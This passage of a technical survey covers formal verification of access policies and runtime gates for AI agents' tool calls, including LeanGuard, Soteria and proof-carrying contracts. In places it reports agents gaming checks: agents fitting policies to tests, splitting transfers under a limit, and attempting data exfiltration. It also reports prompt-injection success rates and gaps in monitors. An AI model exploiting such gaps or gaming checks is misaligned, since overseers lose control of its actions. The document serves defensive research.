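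Backes and colleagues used the same operation to test properties. A customer writes the property as a second policy, called a boundary, in the policy language they already know. For example, to require that files leave a storage area only through the university's own network, the customer writes a boundary that permits downloads from that network and every other kind of action. The requirement holds if the boundary permits everything the real policy permits. A boundary can also be a lower limit, listing what the policy must permit. AWS used such a check to confirm that new users of a security service had granted the service the access it needs.

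In one example, a rule for a message queue is meant to accept messages only "from my topic", but the operator it uses means "if the request names a source, that source must be my topic". A request that names no source satisfies this, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova flagged the rule as open to the world. An agent's tool calls also have optional fields, and anyone who writes conditions on them can make the same mistake.

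Because the policies contain wildcards, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, a class for which no efficient method is known. In practice, though, Zelkova answered 99 per cent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It ran several solvers in parallel, took whichever answer came first, and returned "unknown" when time ran out. It did not yet show the user an example of a request that broke the property. Backes and colleagues listed that feature as future work.

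A harder limit was that most customers never state a property to check. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that few have the skills to do it, so AWS's Access Analyzer derives statements about who has access and asks the customer which ones are intended. In *Stratified abstraction of access control policies*, Backes, Berrueco and colleagues describe the method, which condenses a long policy into a short list of statements of what it allows. For the payment rule, the list might include "the agent can pay any listed supplier a negative amount", which a finance manager could immediately recognise as a problem, even one who would never have thought to ask about it.

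Even a built-in property, such as whether a resource is public, can depend on a threshold that someone chose. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zelkova classifies a policy as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses.

Zelkova examines one policy at a time, so it can give the wrong answer when several policies jointly decide a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a photo store in one customer account and a role called Ace in another. The store's policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole, and Ace's own policy grants Ace access to the store. AWS permits the request because the account delegates its permission to Ace. Analysed alone, the store's policy does not permit Ace anything,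 and neither "and" nor "or" combines the two separate results correctly in every case. The analysis has to model how the engine combines policies. The same applies to an agent whose requests are subject to the user's permissions, the agent's own and the tool's.

AWS released open-source analysis tools for Cedar in 2025. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a developer trying to tidy up a photo-sharing policy. The original policy lets people view photos they own and anyone's public image files. The developer splits it into two permit rules and a forbid rule for private files. Comparing the two versions shows that the new one is less permissive, because the forbid rule also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Changing the forbid rule into an exception on the second permit rule makes the versions equivalent.

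In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved in Lean that five such Cedar analyses have two guarantees, provided the solver is correct. If an analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every well-formed request and set of data. If it reports a violation, the counterexample it returns is real. AWS now runs Zelkova a billion times a day, but by Torlak's account it has only the first guarantee. A demonstration tool built on the proved analyses examined all eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. It found two problems in each of three applications, all of them rules that other rules made redundant or ineffective.

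### Google's verifier for CEL

CEL had no comparable tool until August 2026, when Google announced one built on the solver Z3. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents the tool as a way to check policies that AI agents write or rewrite, because an agent can fit a policy to the existing tests and the policy can still decide other requests wrongly.

Google's first example repeats the bracket error. A policy should allow ports 80 and 443 only in production, but an agent shortens it to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. The verifier compares the two versions and returns a counterexample: the shortened rule allows port 443 when `is_prod` is false. A second command tests whether a condition is true of all inputs. Given "above 1024 or at most 80", which was meant to cover every port, it returns port 81, which the condition misses.

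To test a whole policy, its author writes *invariants*, each with assumptions and an assertion that must follow from them. In the example, the assumptions are that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and the assertion is that the policy refuses it. The verifier finds that the policy allows such a request if it is a privileged request in production, because an earlier rule permits those with or without approval.

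Google claims "zero false positives", meaning that every reported violation is a real, reproducible bug. This relies partly on a third verdict, "Inconclusive", for suspected violations that depend on a custom function the verifier cannot model. By design, this verdict does not stop the developer's automated release process. That spares developers false alarms, but a real flaw behind a custom function could reach production with only a note attached. For a gate that controls payments, "Inconclusive" should count as a failure, as should a solver's "unknown".

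The claim also doesn't cover missed violations. For nested data such as lists of lists, the verifier searches only to a depth that the user sets. Backes and colleagues had criticised an earlier policy analyser for bounding its search in this way, because a violation may lie beyond the bound. Flat conditions such as the payment rule's don't raise this problem. The assumptions matter here too, because a counterexample can be valid under the policy but describe something that never happens in the business, like the negative ledger total.

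### Mutation tests and generated requests

All of these queries take the stated properties as given. Mutation testing assesses how good they are. A tester makes small changes to the policy, producing *mutants*, and counts the mutants that at least one test or query detects.

Suppose the operator of the purchasing agent has three prohibitions, each checked by a query: no payment above 500 euros without a manager's approval, no daily total above 1,500, and no payment to an unlisted supplier. If a tester deletes the supplier condition from the rule, the third query detects the change. The second and third queries detect the version without brackets. But all three queries still pass if the tester lowers the daily limit to 1,400, or even makes the rule refuse everything, because a stricter rule permits nothing new.

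The surviving mutant shows that the list needs a requirement in the other direction, for instance that the rule must permit any payment of 1 to 500 euros to a listed supplier that keeps the total within 1,500. The query for it is

s ∈ L ∧ 1 ≤ a ≤ 500 ∧ t + a ≤ 1500 ∧ ¬Permit(s, t, a, m)

and for the mutant the solver can return t = 1,050 and a = 400. Solvers also remove an old nuisance of mutation testing, the mutant that behaves exactly like the original and so can never fail a test. For ordinary programs such mutants are hard to recognise, but for a policy in a decidable language an equivalence query identifies them.

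Published results for agents so far come from testing the agent's behaviour and workflow rather than a gate's formal policy. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of valid mutants that fail at least one of the available tests. It excludes mutants whose altered behaviour never appears when probed. In the paper's selected results, the tests caught a support agent that skipped authentication and another that cancelled without asking for confirmation. A data agent that invented numbers passed the tests for the first version of its specification but failed those for the second.

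*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) changes the specification of how several agents work together. It found that a test suite can exercise most of the declared agents, tools and connections and still have a low mutation score. Counting the rules that policy tests touch can be misleading in the same way. A test that pays a listed supplier 100 euros touches every condition in the payment rule but detects almost none of the mutants above.

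A mutant may survive because the specification is flawed, even if the tests are adequate. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) classifies surviving mutants by whether the specification is clear on the point, misleading, or either ambiguous or missing the detail, and it attributes survival to inadequate tests only when the specification is clear. In the payment rule, "at most 500" is clear, so the tests should catch a mutant that treats it as "less than 500". If the surviving mutant instead lets approval lift both limits, the company should rewrite the sentence, because its wording allows that reading.

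Mutation changes what is already in the rule, so it can miss a condition that was left out. The original payment rule lacked the condition a ≥ 1, so mutation could not delete it, and the usual changes to signs, numbers and connectives would not have revealed the omission.

Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, many of them odd, produces such cases. A fuzzer that tried zero, negative and enormous amounts would get the gate to approve −100 euros within seconds. But the tester learns that this approval is wrong only if it violates a stated property, a second program gives a different answer, or a person notices. If there is a property to check and the solver can handle the policy, fuzzing adds little because the solver has already covered every input. Fuzzing is more useful for the code around the policy, such as the ledger and the payment tool.

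*SpecRL* (2026) tests specifications written in Dafny against outputs known to be wrong. For inputs with a known correct output, a language model proposes incorrect outputs that a weak specification might accept, such as values that are off by one. The share that the specification rejects is its "empirical completeness score". To test an authorisation policy this way, a company would collect requests that it would certainly refuse and count how many the policy refuses. The score covers only the errors that the model proposes, so a specification can reject all of them and still accept a different one. *SpecRL* also takes its correct outputs from an existing implementation, and a new company policy has no such reference.

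*No Attack Required* (2026) applies fuzzing to agent skills, which are packaged instructions and code that an agent can load. It looks for skills that violate their specification, so it too needs a specification to check them against.

### Second versions, scenarios and reviewers

Two people, or two models, can formalise the same text separately, and a solver can then look for requests on which their versions, P and Q, disagree. These are exactly the requests that satisfy (P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ (¬P ∧ Q). Suppose one author writes the payment rule as the formula above and the other thinks that a manager's approval lifts both limits. The solver can return a listed supplier with t = 1,400, a = 400 and m = true, the same values that exposed the missing brackets. Neither author has made a slip this time, so the company has to decide which reading it wants, and it can judge one concrete payment much more easily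 than two formulas.

Barnett and colleagues provide the best evidence that such comparisons are useful, although they studied an authorisation engine and not a single policy. They had three descriptions of how AWS combines policies: the engine's code, their own formal model, and a program they wrote by hand from the public documentation. They built test cases to cover every combination of policies that sends the engine down a different path, and looked for disagreements between the three. The corner cases they found led AWS to correct and extend its documentation. Testing selected cases does not prove that the three descriptions always agree.

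The method cannot detect an error that both versions share, like the one about cabin upgrades in NOMOS. Language models trained on similar text may be especially likely to misread a policy in the same way. A solver can compare the versions only if they use the same variables, so a flaw in those variables, like the one in managerApproved, affects both versions.

Labelled scenarios are easier to write. Someone who knows the business describes a case and states the right decision, such as "1,200 euros spent, 400 requested, manager approved: refuse". This scenario alone would catch the missing brackets. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends two sets of tests for ARc. Scenarios generated from the rules check whether the rules are correct, and question-and-answer pairs check whether the service translates ordinary text into the right variables. The scenarios should be run first,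 because otherwise a failed question-and-answer test could be due to either a wrong rule or a wrong translation.

Past activity can also provide test cases, and replaying it exposed NOMOS's reversed payment rule. AWS's gate has a log-only mode for the same purpose. AWS says that in this mode the engine computes and records each decision without enforcing it. An operator can run a new policy this way for a week and read through the payments it would have refused. Ordinary traffic is good at exposing rules that are too strict but less likely to expose rules that are too loose, because few people send negative payments or redirect invoices on an average day.

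AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that identifies the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests. This saves labour, but once a policy has been changed to pass the tests, passing them is weak evidence that it is right, for the reason Google gives about agents that fit policies to tests. A cautious operator would keep some tests back and run them only on the finished policy.

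That leaves review by people. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, from o1Labs, which is building cryptographic proofs of compliance, argues that a person should approve the compiled policy that the gate enforces rather than a plain-language summary, because a summary brings back the problem of trusting a translation. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the reviewer can read the compiled form. A finance manager could read the payment rule in Cedar, but nobody could review the many hundreds of rules that ARc can draw from a long document. Even in the short rule, a tired reader could easily overlook a missing pair of brackets. Reviewers probably do better with concrete requests that a solver has picked out, as in Access Analyzer's lists or a comparison of two versions.

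For long documents, ARc produces what AWS calls a fidelity report. It links each rule and variable to the statements it came from and scores the policy for coverage and accuracy, which helps a reviewer find a skipped paragraph or an invented rule. But the score measures only agreement with the source text, so a policy that permits negative amounts can get a perfect score if the handbook never mentions them. There is little evidence on how many errors reviewers catch beyond ARc's small test on airline refunds.

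### When is the list of properties complete?

An operator who has run all these tests still doesn't know whether they cover every question that matters. The available scores can't show this, because a mutation score covers only the changes the tester chose to make, *SpecRL*'s score covers only the wrong answers a model proposed, and a fidelity score measures only agreement with the document.

A solver can find some of the requests that the stated properties fail to settle. Let U be true of the requests that no prohibition rules out, and B of those that the policy must permit. The properties leave the decision open for any request that satisfies U ∧ ¬B. With the three prohibitions and the one requirement from the mutation example, the solver could return a payment of 800 euros with approval, and also one of −100 euros. This is one of the more productive queries an operator can run, because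 it can reveal cases that nobody asked about, such as the negative amount. It finds that case only because the requirement starts at 1 euro. If the requirement had covered "any payment up to 500 euros", the policy would have had to permit a payment of −100 euros, and the query would not have returned it.

To close all such gaps, the operator would have to specify the decision for every request, which amounts to writing the policy a second time. The operator can then prove that the two versions agree, but this does not show that either version is what the company wants.

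The query also covers only the variables in the formula and one request at a time. Suppose an invoice for 900 euros arrives and no manager is available. The agent can make two payments of 450, and the rule permits both. The solver can confirm this problem with a query over two successive payments, but someone has to think of that query first, because the single-payment properties don't reveal the problem. Other errors come from facts and events outside the policy, and no query on the formula can detect them. Operators currently have no way to measure whether the list of properties is complete, so a report that a policy "passed verification" means little without the list.

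## Checking each action and each plan against the policy

Once a policy is in force, the gate has to apply it to each request as it arrives, usually while a customer or another program is waiting. Checking a single request is mostly simple evaluation, because all the values are known. A solver becomes useful when some values are not yet known, especially when an agent submits a plan of several actions before carrying them out.

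### From tool call to decision

After intercepting a tool call, the gate has to collect the facts the policy needs before it can decide, and this step requires the most care. According to *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026), most real-world policies depend on what led up to a request as well as on the request itself. For the payment rule, the gate gets the day's total from the ledger and any approval from the approval system.

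*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate, LeanGuard, that works this way. The model produces an ordinary tool call, which the gate treats as untrusted data. A program called an adapter then takes a snapshot of the backend database and derives the facts from it. Text returned by a tool never counts as evidence, so the gate ignores a note in an order record that the customer has agreed. A customer's confirmation is valid only for one action with its exact arguments and for the state of the database at that moment, and the agent can use it only once. The same design would fix the payment rule's variable managerApproved, which could let last week's approval count as today's.

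Two payments that are each within a spending limit can exceed it together if the gate checks them at almost the same time. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent 1,200 euros and sends two payments of 250. If the gate checks both before either reaches the ledger, it computes a total of 1,450 each time and permits both, which brings the day's total to 1,700. LeanGuard prevents this by recording an admitted call before the tool runs, so the next check counts it. If the tool then times out and nobody knows whether the action went through, the record stays and the gate does not retry automatically.

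LeanGuard refuses a call if any relevant part of the policy raises an error, whereas Cedar ignores a rule that raises one. After a refusal, LeanGuard can show the agent which rules failed and add a hint in plain language, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

### When plain evaluation is enough

When a request specifies every value, ordinary code can check it, because there are no unknown values for a solver to search for. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) compiles policy documents into guard code in advance and runs that code before each action. The gate that Yu and colleagues built also evaluates its rules without a solver. For LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues proved in advance that the program that evaluates policies always agrees with a separate mathematical definition of the policy language. While the agent runs, the gate executes that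 program and constructs no proofs.

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) call a solver before every tool call. A language model, guided by people, translates the policy into SMT-LIB constraints on the call's arguments and on the state that the agent can observe. The solver Z3 checks each planned call against these constraints, and the system blocks any call that violates them. On TauBench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, they report that this reduced policy violations while maintaining overall task accuracy. When every value is fixed, though, ordinary code could do the same check. The practical advantage of using Z3 is that an operator can test and enforce the policy with the same constraints, so there is no second version to keep consistent with the first.

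A solver has real work to do when a value is missing. Suppose the ledger is slow to respond, and the gate knows only that today's total lies between 0 and 1,000 euros. The agent wants to pay a listed supplier 400. The gate should agree only if the payment is allowed for every total in that range, so it searches for one that breaks the rule:

0 ≤ t ≤ 1000 ∧ ¬Permit(s, t, 400, m)

This is unsatisfiable because the new total is at most 1,400. For a payment of 600 with a manager's approval, the solver could return t = 950, so the gate should refuse the payment or wait for the ledger.

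It's easy to get this query backwards and check whether the payment of 600 *can* satisfy the policy. The solver then returns "satisfiable" with t = 0. A gate that allowed the payment on this result would be assuming the total most favourable to approval.

A plan leaves more values open. Suppose the agent plans three payments of 1 to 500 euros each to listed suppliers, without manager approval, and will learn the exact amounts only when it opens the invoices. The query is

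(1 ≤ a₁, a₂, a₃ ≤ 500) ∧ ¬(Permit(s₁, t, a₁, m) ∧ Permit(s₂, t + a₁, a₂, m) ∧ Permit(s₃, t + a₁ + a₂, a₃, m))

If t starts at 0, the solver finds no solution, because the three payments total at most 1,500. If t starts at 100, it can return three payments of 500, which bring the total to 1,600. The solver covers all 125 million combinations of whole-euro amounts without trying each one. A person could check this small case by adding the three maximums, but that gets harder once the plan branches on the contents of the invoices.

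A gate that checks only individual calls would permit the first two payments of 500 euros and refuse the third. The agent would stay within the policy, but if the payments were for three parts of one machine, the company would have bought only two of them. Checking the plan first lets the agent cap each payment at 466 euros, or ask for a higher limit, before making any payment.

The plan's safety from t = 0 also depends on nobody else spending from the same allowance. If another agent pays 100 euros after the first payment, the safety result no longer holds, so the gate still has to check each payment when it happens.

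### What LeanGuard stopped and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 tasks from τ²-bench with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, some tasks in this benchmark require the agent to make a correct change and others to refuse a forbidden one. To succeed, the agent must leave the database in the right state and satisfy a set of plain-language statements. The 45 rules in LeanGuard's policies for the benchmark cover 43 tools and were drafted with a language model, then corrected by hand.

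The agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 runs, without the gate and none with it. This follows from the design as long as every call passes through the gate, so the effect on ordinary work is more informative. Task success fell from 72.7 per cent without the gate to 68.9 per cent when the gate reported only that a refused call had not run, a statistically significant loss. Success was 70.9 per cent when the gate also returned its reasons, and the remaining difference could be chance. The effect varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5 points for the largest model.

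Returning reasons also reduced repeated attempts, from 983 blocked calls to 719. The share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. These models still failed to recover from most refusals, though some of those were for actions the policy never allows.

The Lean policy covers only what a gate can check on tool calls. For a broader measure, Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge whether each run broke the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of runs without the gate and 6.5 per cent with the gate and its reasons. They audited the remaining cases and found requirements missing from the Lean policy, mistakes by the judge, and false confirmations. The false confirmations occurred because, in these tests, another language model stood in for the trusted screen on which a customer would confirm.

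The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against prompt injection. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, and of indirect ones from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. However, the agents had permission only to read data in this test, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. This restriction blocks harmful writes along with legitimate ones, so the telecom tasks, which rarely need writes, are a fairer test. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 per cent. The gate checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an attack whose harm lies in the agent's reply, such as false medical advice.

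As well as giving a reason, LeanGuard can search for a corrected call. It tries a finite list of changes to the arguments until it finds one that satisfies the policy and preserves the user's intent, as defined in advance. If it succeeds, it returns the corrected call with a proof that Lean can check. In the paper's example, an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100, and the search reduces a request for another 70 to 40. Whether this helps depends on the task, since a smaller amount may be acceptable for a donation but won't settle an invoice for 70.

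Of 1,613 policy refusals on τ²-bench, 252 were due to the values of arguments. The search found a proved repair for 88 of these, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of the others needed an earlier step, the customer's approval or a different tool, or should not have led to any call. Of the 88 repairs, 64 changed a refund to go to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals after the tests, so no agent received a repair. In 22 cases, the agent had later made the repaired call by itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs are often sensible, though agents that find the right call may be doing better in general.

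### A claim of zero attacks and zero false alarms

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that makes the agent state each action as a record with typed fields. The gate translates the record into logic by fixed rules, and the Z3 solver checks whether the action and the current state are consistent with a set of security rules. If they are, the action runs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded and that there were no false positives in the scenarios they evaluated.

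The two zeros come from one simulated task. An agent transfers money under a daily limit of 500, and only a user with a privilege level of at least 10 may change the limit. In one attack the agent splits a large transfer into small ones, and in the other it tries to change the limit. The gate enforces two rules, where o is the total sent so far, ℓ the limit and p the privilege level:

o ≤ ℓ and (ℓ ≠ 500 → p ≥ 10)

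Any correct implementation would score zero on both counts in this task, because the attacks are sequences that break one of these rules, the harmless sequences satisfy every constraint, and the gate enforces the same rules. The test therefore supports the claim that the implementation worked in the trials. It doesn't measure how often the gate would allow a harmful action that breaks neither rule, or refuse a legitimate one that its designers had not thought of. Wu and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrative, and acknowledge that the gate proves compliance with the stated rules and not the absence of unsafe behaviour.

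One of the two systems used for comparison was an access-control gate that checked each transfer in isolation. It scored 50 per cent accuracy with four of the five models that produced results. It kept no running total, so it could not have enforced a daily limit. The payment rule, evaluated with t from the ledger, would stop split transfers without a solver. The comparison is therefore good evidence for tracking past actions, but it provides little evidence about whether that tracking requires Z3.

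Wu and colleagues also prove that their gate keeps the system within the rules at every step. The proof assumes that every action passes through the gate, that the agent cannot change the rules, and that executing an action does exactly what its record specifies. The record and the state must also fix every value, because the gate runs an action when Z3 answers "satisfiable", and Z3 could otherwise fill in a missing value, such as the ledger total, with one that satisfies the rules. The argument about split transfers assumes that the total sent never falls. That fails if an amount can be negative, which is the same gap that the payment rule originally had. Neither the two rules nor the definition of a transfer excludes negative amounts, although the record's format may.

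In a second scenario, an agent running on the model Kimi k2.5 had instructions to move confidential data out of a company's internal network. It made 12 attempts at various steps. It read the data, but the gate then marked the session and, because of that mark, refused to let it connect to the public internet. The agent eventually gave up. This usefully demonstrates a rule about information flow, but a single run can't establish a success rate.

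*The Same Zero* (2026) argues more generally that identical zero attack rates can imply different guarantees. Its experiment separately counts how often a model proposes a dangerous call and how often the call changes the system. If the model never proposes one, a zero attack rate doesn't show whether the gate works. Wu and colleagues also tried a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it produced no valid executions, so they rightly list no score for it instead of another zero.

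### Verifying a plan before the first step

In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), the programming-language designer Erik Meijer argues that an agent should write its whole plan as a program, and that nothing should execute until a verifier has shown that the program is safe. The agent should never run its tools in a loop, deciding each step as it goes. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Meijer thinks the opposite holds for agents, and that allowing a harmful action is worse than rejecting a safe plan, because the action can do serious damage while the model can easily write another plan.

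Meijer's example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for one dollar. In his proposal, the business rules define the allowed combinations of customer, model and price, and the agent's plan defines the deals it might make. The plan is safe if every one of those deals is allowed. A solver can test this the way Zelkova compares two access policies, and the one-dollar sale is a counterexample if the rules include a minimum price. For data leaks, the solver would look for a path in the program from a protected source, such as the keyboard, to the web.

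This works only if the plan is in a language that a solver can reason about. Meijer rejects Python because importing a library can change what later code does, even the result of 2 + 3. He uses his own small language, based on simple logical rules. He gives no measurements, and his claim that little is lost when a plan is rejected is the weakest part of the argument. LeanGuard's read-only test shows how much useful work a strict gate can prevent. Meijer's design also depends on a model to translate the user's request into a new specification for each task, and nobody has reviewed that translation.

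*Soteria* implements and evaluates a similar idea. The model writes a plan as a graph in a restricted language. Each node is a stage of the work, each edge can make a tool call, and conditions on earlier results determine which edge to take. Dafny then checks that every tool call satisfies the tool's contract (for example, that a payment amount is positive), that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every route through the plan obeys the policy. A plan that pays only if the amount is at most 500 or a manager has approved, for example, would get stuck on an unapproved invoice of 800 if it had no other next step.

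To check rules about the order of actions, the verifier adds a log of tool calls that exists only in the proof. For example, an airline policy requires the agent to check that no flight on a reservation has already departed before cancelling it. Formally, every cancellation must have an earlier check of the same reservation that returned "true". Suppose a plan looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if it is within 24 hours. On the branch that cancels, the log contains a cancellation but no check, so Dafny rejects the plan. The model then gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times.

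Plan checking can also enforce duties that come after an action. One benchmark rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate checking the write request can't determine whether the read will follow, but a plan check can establish that every successful route through the plan includes it.

The agent can still depart from the plan, so a monitor checks each call against the same rules before it runs. The monitor uses the actual values and the log of real calls, and needs no solver. Across 207 tasks on three benchmarks and four models, *Soteria* reports no violations. No other system tested avoided violations on more than 93 per cent of tasks in any benchmark. Here too, violations were counted against the same rules that the monitor enforces, and the researchers corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

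The effect on completed work is less predictable. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, the results were:

| Benchmark | Most tasks completed by any other system, violations ignored | Most tasks completed by any other system without a violation | *Soteria* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ²-bench) | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (τ²-bench) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| File and document work (Toolathlon) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

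On the retail tasks, the agent without a gate often collected all the information and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. A plan that named the next step prevented this. On Toolathlon, agents without plans completed more tasks but often broke rules such as the requirement to read a file back. Whether the plan helped there depends on how much the operator cares about those rules.

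Verification itself accounted for little of the improvement in a separate airline test. With GPT-5.4-mini, the rate of success without violations was 44 per cent with an unverified plan and 46 per cent with a verified one. Letting the model build plans from ready-made parts raised the rate to 50 per cent, and adding the monitor raised it to 60. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification made no difference to success, and the monitor raised it from 38 to 62 per cent. The test didn't combine the monitor with an unverified plan, so it doesn't show what verification adds once a monitor is in place.

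The ready-made parts made verification much easier. Dafny accepted 65 of 68 plans built with them, against 38 of 60 built without them. But when the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, *Soteria* averaged 50.8 per cent success and AgentSpec, a simpler run-time monitor, averaged 48.0 per cent. The confidence intervals overlap, so *Soteria*'s advantage over a good monitor may be small for that model.

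### Undecided plans, delay and cost

A gate should refuse a single payment that the solver can't decide, but there are more options for an undecided plan. *Soteria* gives Dafny 10 seconds for each stage of the plan. If no version passes within the allowed retries, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan and a warning about the rules that remain unproved. The monitor still checks each call, so the agent can't break a rule about past events just because Dafny ran out of time. However, the agent may get stuck halfway, and the monitor detects a missing follow-up step only at the end of the task. The stricter mode is a better choice for irreversible payments because it runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the plan doesn't provide for at that stage.

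The time a solver takes on a single call is rarely a problem. Wu and colleagues measured 0.44 milliseconds for Z3 and 0.0011 milliseconds for the simple access-control gate. Both are negligible compared with the 15 seconds a language model took when it judged the same actions. The Z3 figure leaves out the time to collect the facts.

Planning takes longer, mainly because the model has to write the plan. In *Soteria*'s airline test, the median planning time per turn was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model, and the slowest one per cent of turns took about 5 to 8 seconds or more. The agent wrote a new plan each time the customer spoke, which raised the average cost of a task with Claude Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents. The monitor also saved time by blocking bad calls early, so the agent didn't have to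 recover from them.

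## Requiring the agent to supply a formal proof

When *Soteria* verifies a plan, the operator's software searches for the proof, and the search can run out of time. The operator can instead leave the search to the agent and refuse any action submitted without a proof. The gate then only has to check proofs, which is usually faster than finding them and takes a much simpler program.

### Proof-carrying code

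The idea of requiring a proof comes from operating systems. A program that needs only a few of the network packets reaching a computer runs fastest if the filter that selects them is inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. But a faulty or malicious filter there could read or overwrite anything. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a kernel that publishes a safety policy and accepts only programs that come with a formal proof that they obey it.

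Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the method in more detail. The untrusted supplier computes a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the program. If the formula has a proof, the program obeys the policy. The supplier finds the proof and attaches it to the program. The recipient uses the same procedure to compute the formula from the program it received, then checks that the attached proof proves that formula, so a dishonest supplier can't substitute a valid proof of some other formula. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program also obeys the policy.

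Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the steps are already written down. Finding a proof for a program with a loop requires finding an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. One of Necula's examples adds up the numbers in a list, and its invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds a whole number. Checking this invariant takes two short arguments, one for the start of the loop and one for a single pass. Necula considered finding invariants the main difficulty in the general case, and he doubted that his way of generating proofs would scale to realistic programs.

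No procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is safe. A gate that must always decide by itself therefore has to refuse some safe programs or restrict the language, as Meijer does. If the gate instead checks a proof supplied with the program, it can accept any program that the supplier has proved safe.

Necula's packet filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in an interpreted language because he wrote them in hand-tuned assembly code. Each filter needed only one proof, which covered every later run. An agent makes each payment only once, so it needs a new proof for every payment.

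### How the obligation for one call is formed

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this division of labour to an agent's tool calls. Two parties, such as a client and the company whose agent does the work, sign a formal contract. The agent then runs inside the *Airlock*, a sandbox that executes a tool call only if the agent supplies a proof that the call complies with the contract. The agent can act on the outside world only through the contract's tools. Before signing, the parties use remote attestation to confirm which software the Airlock is running.

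A contract has six parts:

- *States* are the possible contents of the relevant records, such as money committed, bookings made and messages sent.
- The *clauses* are a predicate C that every state must satisfy while the contract is active.
- The *view* is the part of the state that the agent can see.
- The *tools* are the operations the agent may request, each with a model of its effects.
- The *control step* is an operation that only the Airlock can run, between the agent's calls.
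- The *stop test* determines whether the contract is active.

A *tool model* D(i, s, s′) is true if the state may be s′ at some moment while the tool runs on input i, starting from state s. It must cover failed and half-finished runs, and changes that other people cause during the run, such as a hotel cancelling a booking. The model must include every state that occurs, though it may also include some that never do.

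Suppose the agent requests a call with input i after seeing the view v. The Airlock itself forms the statement that the agent must prove, called the *obligation*. It says that for every active state s that satisfies C and would look like v to the agent:

1. D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one state s′, and
2. C(s′) holds for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds.

Without the first condition, a call that the model doesn't cover would automatically satisfy the second, much as contradictory assumptions make every solver query unsatisfiable.

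For the payment rule, the clause could limit the day's reserved spending to 1,500 euros. The view shows a total of 1,200, and in the model a payment either leaves the total unchanged or adds its amount. To pay 250 euros, the agent must prove that both possible totals, 1,200 and 1,450, are at most 1,500. No proof exists for a payment of 400 euros, because the total could reach 1,600. The payment tool can also have a precondition that a manager has approved any payment above 500 euros, which the agent must prove as well.

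Finding a proof takes time, and the state may change meanwhile. Each request therefore specifies the view it is based on and how many control steps it may wait. The proof has to cover every state that those steps could produce. The Airlock runs one call at a time and rejects requests based on a view from before the last call, so two payments cannot both rely on the same old total. LeanGuard solves the same problem by recording each payment before it runs.

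The control step keeps the contract's clauses true when the agent is making no requests. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs jobs on rented computers, and the clause requires the budget to cover the current bill plus the cost of shutting down. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the bill is 92, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and shutting them down takes up to 3 minutes. If the Airlock starts the shutdown now, the final bill will be at most 98 euros, but if it waits another 2 minutes, the bill could reach 102. The control step therefore has to stop the jobs now. A gate that only evaluates requests would not act, because the agent has requested nothing.

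### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The clauses are:

spent ≤ 2000 ∧ disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ (rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h)

The middle part means that only the consulate may receive the traveller's passport. The expert in this example is a language model that rates hotels out of 10 from photos and reviews, using a prompt that both parties fixed at signing. The Airlock holds the passport, along with 300 euros in escrow that it will either pay to the agency or return to the family.

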